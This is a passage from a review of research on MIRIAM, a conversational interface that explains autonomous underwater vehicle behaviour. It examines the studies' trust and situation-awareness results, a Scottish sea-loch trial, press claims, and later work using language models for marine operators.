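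The 2023 results also cast doubt on the earlier ratings. When an AUV engineer in 2018 agreed that an explanation had increased their understanding, they were reporting something close to confidence, and the later study found that confidence can rise without any improvement in understanding. The engineers may have been right, and they knew far more about their vehicles than the public knew about inspection robots, but their ratings cannot establish that their understanding had improved.

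Trust ratings were also a poor guide to which style of explanation helped people. In 2023, context alone improved accuracy, while action and history did not, yet trust ratings for the two styles did not differ significantly.

It is also unclear how much trust the inspection robot deserved. Participants had just watched it fail in five of seven missions. A good explanation might justify some trust by showing that a failure had a simple cause, such as a flat battery, but a high trust rating is not necessarily a good result. Robb and colleagues concluded that explanations can help rebuild trust after an error. However, they measured trust only at the end, so they could show that it was higher in one group than another, but not that it had fallen and recovered.

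More recent work on other systems has found similar gaps between what people like and what helps them. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) reports that users preferred summaries because they felt comfortable, but warns that "ease of use does not mean adequacy". People who could reveal the details step by step took in much more than those who read summaries, with about the same mental effort. MIRIAM's chat allows something like this, because an operator can read a brief reason and then ask why. The 2018 study could not test this because participants only watched recorded conversations.

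Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied programs that choose actions according to their beliefs and goals. Such a program can shorten its explanation by saying only why it chose one action over the alternative the user has in mind. In one example, a program fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation lists six factors, but only two are needed to explain why it didn't take a colleague's card. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred these shorter answers and that the answers increased trust and *perceived* understanding. But giving an explanation had no clear benefit over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. The 2018 MIRIAM study could not have detected this because everyone in it received explanations.

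## Tests with operators, the sea trial and reception

In the 2018 questionnaire on explanations, people judged their own understanding. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, published a month earlier, Robb and colleagues tested whether chat helped with situation awareness by asking participants factual questions about a mission and marking the answers. The version of MIRIAM they used answered factual questions and sent alerts, but did not yet explain the vehicle's behaviour.

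### Eight questions about a speeded-up mission

All 16 participants helped develop SeeTrack at SeeByte and took part during working hours. Robb and colleagues wanted people who already knew the map, because beginners might have used the chat only to avoid learning SeeTrack. This made the test harder for MIRIAM in one way, but the participants were engineers assessing their own employer's project, not navy or survey crews.

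Each person watched a recorded simulation of a one-vehicle mission at eight times normal speed, with a working chat window beside it. The researcher paused the mission at set points and asked eight questions in all. Some required only a fact, such as the mission's total progress, while others required a prediction, such as whether the battery would last to the recovery point. "Don't know" counted as wrong. After each answer, participants said whether they had got it from the chat, SeeTrack or both.

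The participants answered 85% of the questions correctly on average, or nearly seven out of eight. They used chat for an average of 6.3 answers and SeeTrack for 3.9, with answers that drew on both counted in each total. If every answer drew on at least one of the two, about four came from chat alone, two from both, and fewer than two from SeeTrack alone. Robb and colleagues had not expected people who had helped to build SeeTrack to rely more on chat.

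People who used chat more tended to have better situation awareness. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for spatial cognitive style, a preference for thinking in diagrams and layouts. People with a stronger preference used chat less and scored lower on awareness. SeeTrack use correlated negatively with awareness (−0.58), but this adds little separate evidence, because any answer people got from chat alone was one they didn't get from SeeTrack.

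### Why the correlation does not show that chat helped

Everyone in the study had both the chat and the map because Robb and colleagues thought 16 people were too few to split into groups. They could therefore compare how often people used each source, but not how well people would have done with SeeTrack alone. More attentive engineers may have both asked more questions and kept better track of the mission. The size of the correlation is also uncertain with so few people, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9.

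The test also suited the chat, because MIRIAM's designers had built it to answer questions about progress, timing and vehicle status, and the researcher asked about much the same things. Participants could apparently look up an answer after hearing the question, since the team timed them and later asked whether the information had been easy to get. If so, the score partly measures how easily people can find a fact when asked, whereas an operator at sea also has to notice problems that nobody has asked about.

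The abstract says that the interface can help "irrespective of cognitive styles", which goes further than the analysis. Adjusting for spatial style removes its influence from the overall correlation but does not show that chat helps people who prefer maps.

Robb and colleagues concluded that adding chat "can improve" awareness compared with graphics alone. In the introduction to their paper on the sea trial, also from 2018, they write that the earlier study had shown an improvement, but later they write only that chat was "associated with" better awareness, which is accurate. They could have tested the stronger claim, even with 16 people, by having each engineer do one mission with chat and one without, in varying order.

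### What the engineers could not ask

MIRIAM answered 86.4% of questions appropriately, excluding misspelt questions and those outside its subject. With those included, the figure fell to 78.8%. All the failures on questions within its subject came from wordings the parser did not cover. One engineer said it was hard to think of another way to phrase a question once you had one in mind.

Another engineer asked what a "general electric fault" was, and MIRIAM could not explain the term. This is a serious gap in a system that sends fault alerts. Half the participants praised how easily or quickly they could get information, and five liked the notifications, but two said there was sometimes too much information. One of them suspected that the speeded-up mission made the updates seem too frequent.

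The engineers gave SeeTrack and MIRIAM together a usability score of about 76 out of 100 (the paper gives both 75.6 and 76.6). Their median satisfaction with the chat alone was lower, at 3 out of 5. Robb and colleagues acknowledged that novelty might have influenced the results and planned longer studies.

Drawing on these comments, the team added some missing mission data, definitions of general terms, explanations of behaviour, and speech to later versions. The study came out seven months after "Explain Yourself" but tested an older version of the system, so it cannot show whether "why" and "why not" answers improve situation awareness.

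In 2019 the group published a qualitative study of twelve marine research scientists and engineers who had used a prototype conversational agent. The study produced nine recommendations on what such an agent should tell people and how to phrase it. A study like this can reveal needs that a questionnaire would miss, but it was not designed to measure whether the agent improved anyone's awareness or decisions.

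### The sea-loch trial

MIRIAM first worked with a real vehicle in 2018, in a Scottish sea loch. The trials took six days, spread over about six weeks. The team installed the underwater modems first, then set up a relay to the shore, and tested MIRIAM last.

The vehicle was an IVER-3, an AUV just over two metres long that surveys the seabed with sonar. A crew in a small boat planned its mission, uploaded the plan and launched the vehicle. The operator was in a control room on shore, which had no underwater modem, so the AUV sent its messages by sound to a Sonobot, a small uncrewed surface vessel, which passed them on by Wi-Fi. A laptop in the control room displayed SeeTrack and the MIRIAM chat.

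The arrangement worked. The operator followed a simple mission with one small survey area and questioned MIRIAM about it while the vehicle was in the water.

The trial also exposed two faults that simulation had hidden:

- **Finding the vehicle.** The simulator treated AUVs as if they were always available over Wi-Fi. MIRIAM's software for discovering vehicles was therefore not ready for contact that comes and goes, which is normal underwater.
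- **Reporting its position.** The IVER-3's messages had a different format from the simulated ones. MIRIAM relayed the mission plan and objectives correctly, but the difference affected the vehicle's GPS location.

The second fault affected the data used to answer questions such as "Where is Vehicle0?" Neither fault could have appeared in the 2018 user studies, because all the participants watched simulated missions.

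The trial tested whether the parts would work together. Robb and colleagues do not report how many questions the operator asked, how many MIRIAM answered correctly, or how long the answers took. They describe the "why" and "why not" explanations as a feature of the prototype, but report no test of them at sea. They did not measure trust or situation awareness either.

### Hastie's public case and the plan with Total

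Hastie presented MIRIAM to the offshore industry in a December 2020 interview, Turner's *A question of trust*. She argued that the main obstacle to using robots offshore was adoption, particularly where the operator could not see the robot, and that operators would have more confidence in a robot that could explain itself. She described the goal as a "collaborative team member" that would increase awareness and eliminate unnecessary aborts, though the group had not counted aborts in any of its 2018 studies.

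After the 2018 questionnaire, Hastie advised keeping explanations for experts complete but brief. She added that a short explanation might make an inexperienced operator feel the system was not transparent enough, which is reasonable, but the questionnaire had not tested it.

The article makes stronger claims than the trial paper. Turner, not quoting Hastie, writes that the first prototype was tried with real AUVs at Loch Linnhe, "successfully increasing situational awareness and trust", and also helped with training. This appears to be the 2018 trial, which measured neither awareness nor trust. The claim about awareness may come from the SeeByte engineers' simulated mission, where chat use and awareness were only correlated. The claim about trust has even less support, since the 2018 questionnaire had not shown that explanations raised trust. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had written earlier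 in 2020 that MIRIAM had been used to help train operators, but that does not show what the trainees learned.

By then MIRIAM was no longer limited to AUVs. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues describe a version that could control drones and ground robots as well as report on them, and speak through a robot head. The ORCA Hub was working with the French oil and gas company Total to adapt it for robots on energy platforms. Operators would talk to a digital twin, a computer replica of the robot and its surroundings. They could ask where the robot was going and why, or request a picture of a particular valve. The database contained millions of named objects, which made it harder to work out what an operator meant, so MIRIAM had to narrow them down using the robot's location and the earlier conversation.

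The first planned job was routine inspection with a tracked robot at Total's Shetland Gas Plant. Turner's article describes this in the future tense, so it is not evidence that the robot was used regularly.

### Who took up the work

Citations and downloads are a rough measure of academic interest. In March 2026, Heriot-Watt's research portal listed 416 downloads for *Explainable Autonomy* and 28 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. The October 2018 demonstration paper by Hastie and colleagues had 238 downloads and 12 citations. In July 2026, the portal listed 86 downloads for *Explain Yourself* but no citation count, perhaps because Scopus does not cover the workshop.

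The portal does not identify the citing papers. Some of the 28 may be by Hastie's own group, so the number of independent citations in Scopus could be much lower. The citations that are easy to trace come from the group itself. The 2019 seminar report edited by Greenyer and colleagues lists both explanation papers, but apparently in the references for the group's own contribution. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues cited *Explainable Autonomy* in 2020 for its results on mental models.

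Two surveys of robots that explain themselves cite none of the MIRIAM papers. Han and Norton (2019), in *Towards A Robot Explanation System*, concentrated on robots that share a space with people, so a vehicle several kilometres away was outside their main subject. Their proposal was still similar to MIRIAM. Experts would describe the robot's states, and the system would give a short explanation first and more detail on request. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, focused on robots that learn and plan for themselves. They wrote that existing methods were still frameworks for particular domains in simulation. MIRIAM had answered questions about a real vehicle three years earlier, but no test of its explanations outside simulation had been published.

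SeeByte worked with Gavriilidis and colleagues on surrogate models in 2023 and helped to fund another study of explanations in 2024. The company had clearly stayed interested in the problem, but the papers describe research prototypes, not a product that customers use. It is not known whether SeeByte or Total ever put MIRIAM into regular service. Neither would necessarily have announced it, especially for military customers.

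### Language models in the same role

MIRIAM's parser failed on unfamiliar wording, and the version SeeByte's engineers tested could not define a fault. Large language models can usually interpret unfamiliar wording and define faults. *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (2024), by Gavriilidis, Konstas, Hastie and colleagues, tested their use in generating explanations.

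The team recorded simulated marine missions using MOOS-IvP, an open-source alternative to Neptune. GPT-3.5 wrote questions and explanations for the recorded data, and the team trained three small open models on the resulting 8,051 examples. The best, Mistral-7B, scored 98% for "semantic accuracy", which is generous because the formula also gives credit for words that do not refer to the mission. Its precision, a stricter measure, was 88%, so about one in eight of the details it mentioned did not match the input. Some of these may have been legitimate, because a "what if" answer has to mention things that are not happening. Neither score measures whether the model gave the real reason for the vehicle's behaviour.

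Twenty-one people from robotics companies and universities, most of them familiar with autonomous vehicles, then watched missions with three kinds of explanation. They answered multiple-choice questions about the vehicle's decisions, its surroundings and its internal state, such as sensor readings. Someone guessing would have got 33% of the answers right on average.

| Explanation | Decisions | Surroundings | Internal state | All questions |
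|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 100% | 47% | 68% | 76% |
| Why not | 76% | 78% | 36% | 70% |
| What if | 55% | 77% | 56% | 60% |

No single kind of explanation was best for everything. "Why" explanations worked very well for questions about decisions, but people who read them did worst on questions about the vehicle's surroundings. All the scores were above chance, which Gavriilidis and colleagues took as evidence that explanations improve awareness. But the participants had also watched the mission and might have beaten chance without any explanation. The study, like *Keep Me in the Loop*, which it built on, had no comparison group to rule this out.

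In a second test, people chose between explanations without knowing the source of each. They preferred templates written by experts in 70% of cases and the language model's text in 15%. Each question offered two templates and only one model-written explanation, so the preference for templates is weaker than these percentages suggest. Among the choices that favoured one type, about 82% went to templates, compared with the 67% expected from random choice. Gavriilidis and colleagues acknowledged that the format might have influenced the preference. They still favoured language models for future work because templates take a long time to write and work poorly when situations change.

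Later systems give the language model more to do. In *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning*, Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn an operator's instructions for a hull inspection into structured tasks and to summarise the results. They report that the interface reduced the operator's mental workload, but give no measurement of it. Co-author Andrea Munafo had worked on explanations at SeeByte.

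Ellis, Tran and colleagues at Heriot-Watt (2026) built a system, described in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, that judges whether a vehicle can do a mission, plans it and carries it out, while the operator approves or edits the actions. The system gives its language models facts from an ontology, a structured database of vehicles, missions and the equipment each mission needs. Yvan Petillot, a co-author, had also worked on the sea-loch trial.

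The ontology made a large difference in one test. The mission was to inspect a structure and test its anodes, the metal parts that protect it from corrosion, but the vehicle had no arm to test them with. With the mission's requirements from the ontology, the best model correctly classified the mission as only partly possible in all five runs. Without them, it was right in two of five runs. The models sometimes classified the whole mission as possible, and when they identified a problem, they named the wrong missing component.

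Ellis and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, with no faults during the mission and no study of operators. Even with the ontology, the best model produced a workable plan for the anode mission in only two runs out of five. The models tested could run on a single workstation, so the error rates may not apply to the strongest models available in 2026.

Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), of NATO's maritime research centre in Italy, make the most cautious proposal. In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, they argue that language models should advise operators while conventional software controls the vehicle. They consider fault diagnosis the most promising use. A model could read the alarms and logs, put the events in order, and suggest which component failed first. It could also run on the vehicle and choose which information is most worth sending over a slow acoustic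 link. Their paper, from November 2026, draws on experience of sea trials but reports no experiment. None of these three later papers cites MIRIAM, although Celi and colleagues propose a role for language models close to the one Hastie's group gave MIRIAM.

### Invented answers and missing answers

Celi and colleagues warn that language models may invent information, give inconsistent answers, or misjudge causes and the order of events. They expect these problems to be worse underwater, where data arrive late and incomplete. An operator who asks why a vehicle has surfaced might get a convincing reason that isn't in the data.

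MIRIAM's templates avoid some of this by copying figures straight from the database, although answers can still contain an old figure or a wrong reason from the expert's tree. Templates also make errors easier to trace, because an engineer can find the database entry or branch that produced the answer. Failures are easier to notice as well, because MIRIAM reports when it does not recognise a question, whereas a language model may answer anyway.

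The two approaches can be combined. Robb and colleagues suggested in 2018 that machine learning could handle a wider range of questions within fixed rules. For example, a language model could interpret the question, and a template could supply the answer from the database. This would prevent the system from inventing a battery level, but the system could still misinterpret the question and correctly answer a different one.

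Operators may not catch that kind of mistake. In *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, people typed reports to a different agent, which converted them into a structured form for the user to accept or reject. The agent was right 92% of the time, and users accepted some of its misinterpretations, possibly because they had come to expect it to be right. If every reply named the vehicle and the quantity, an operator who asked about Vehicle1 would at least have a chance to notice that the answer was about Vehicle0.
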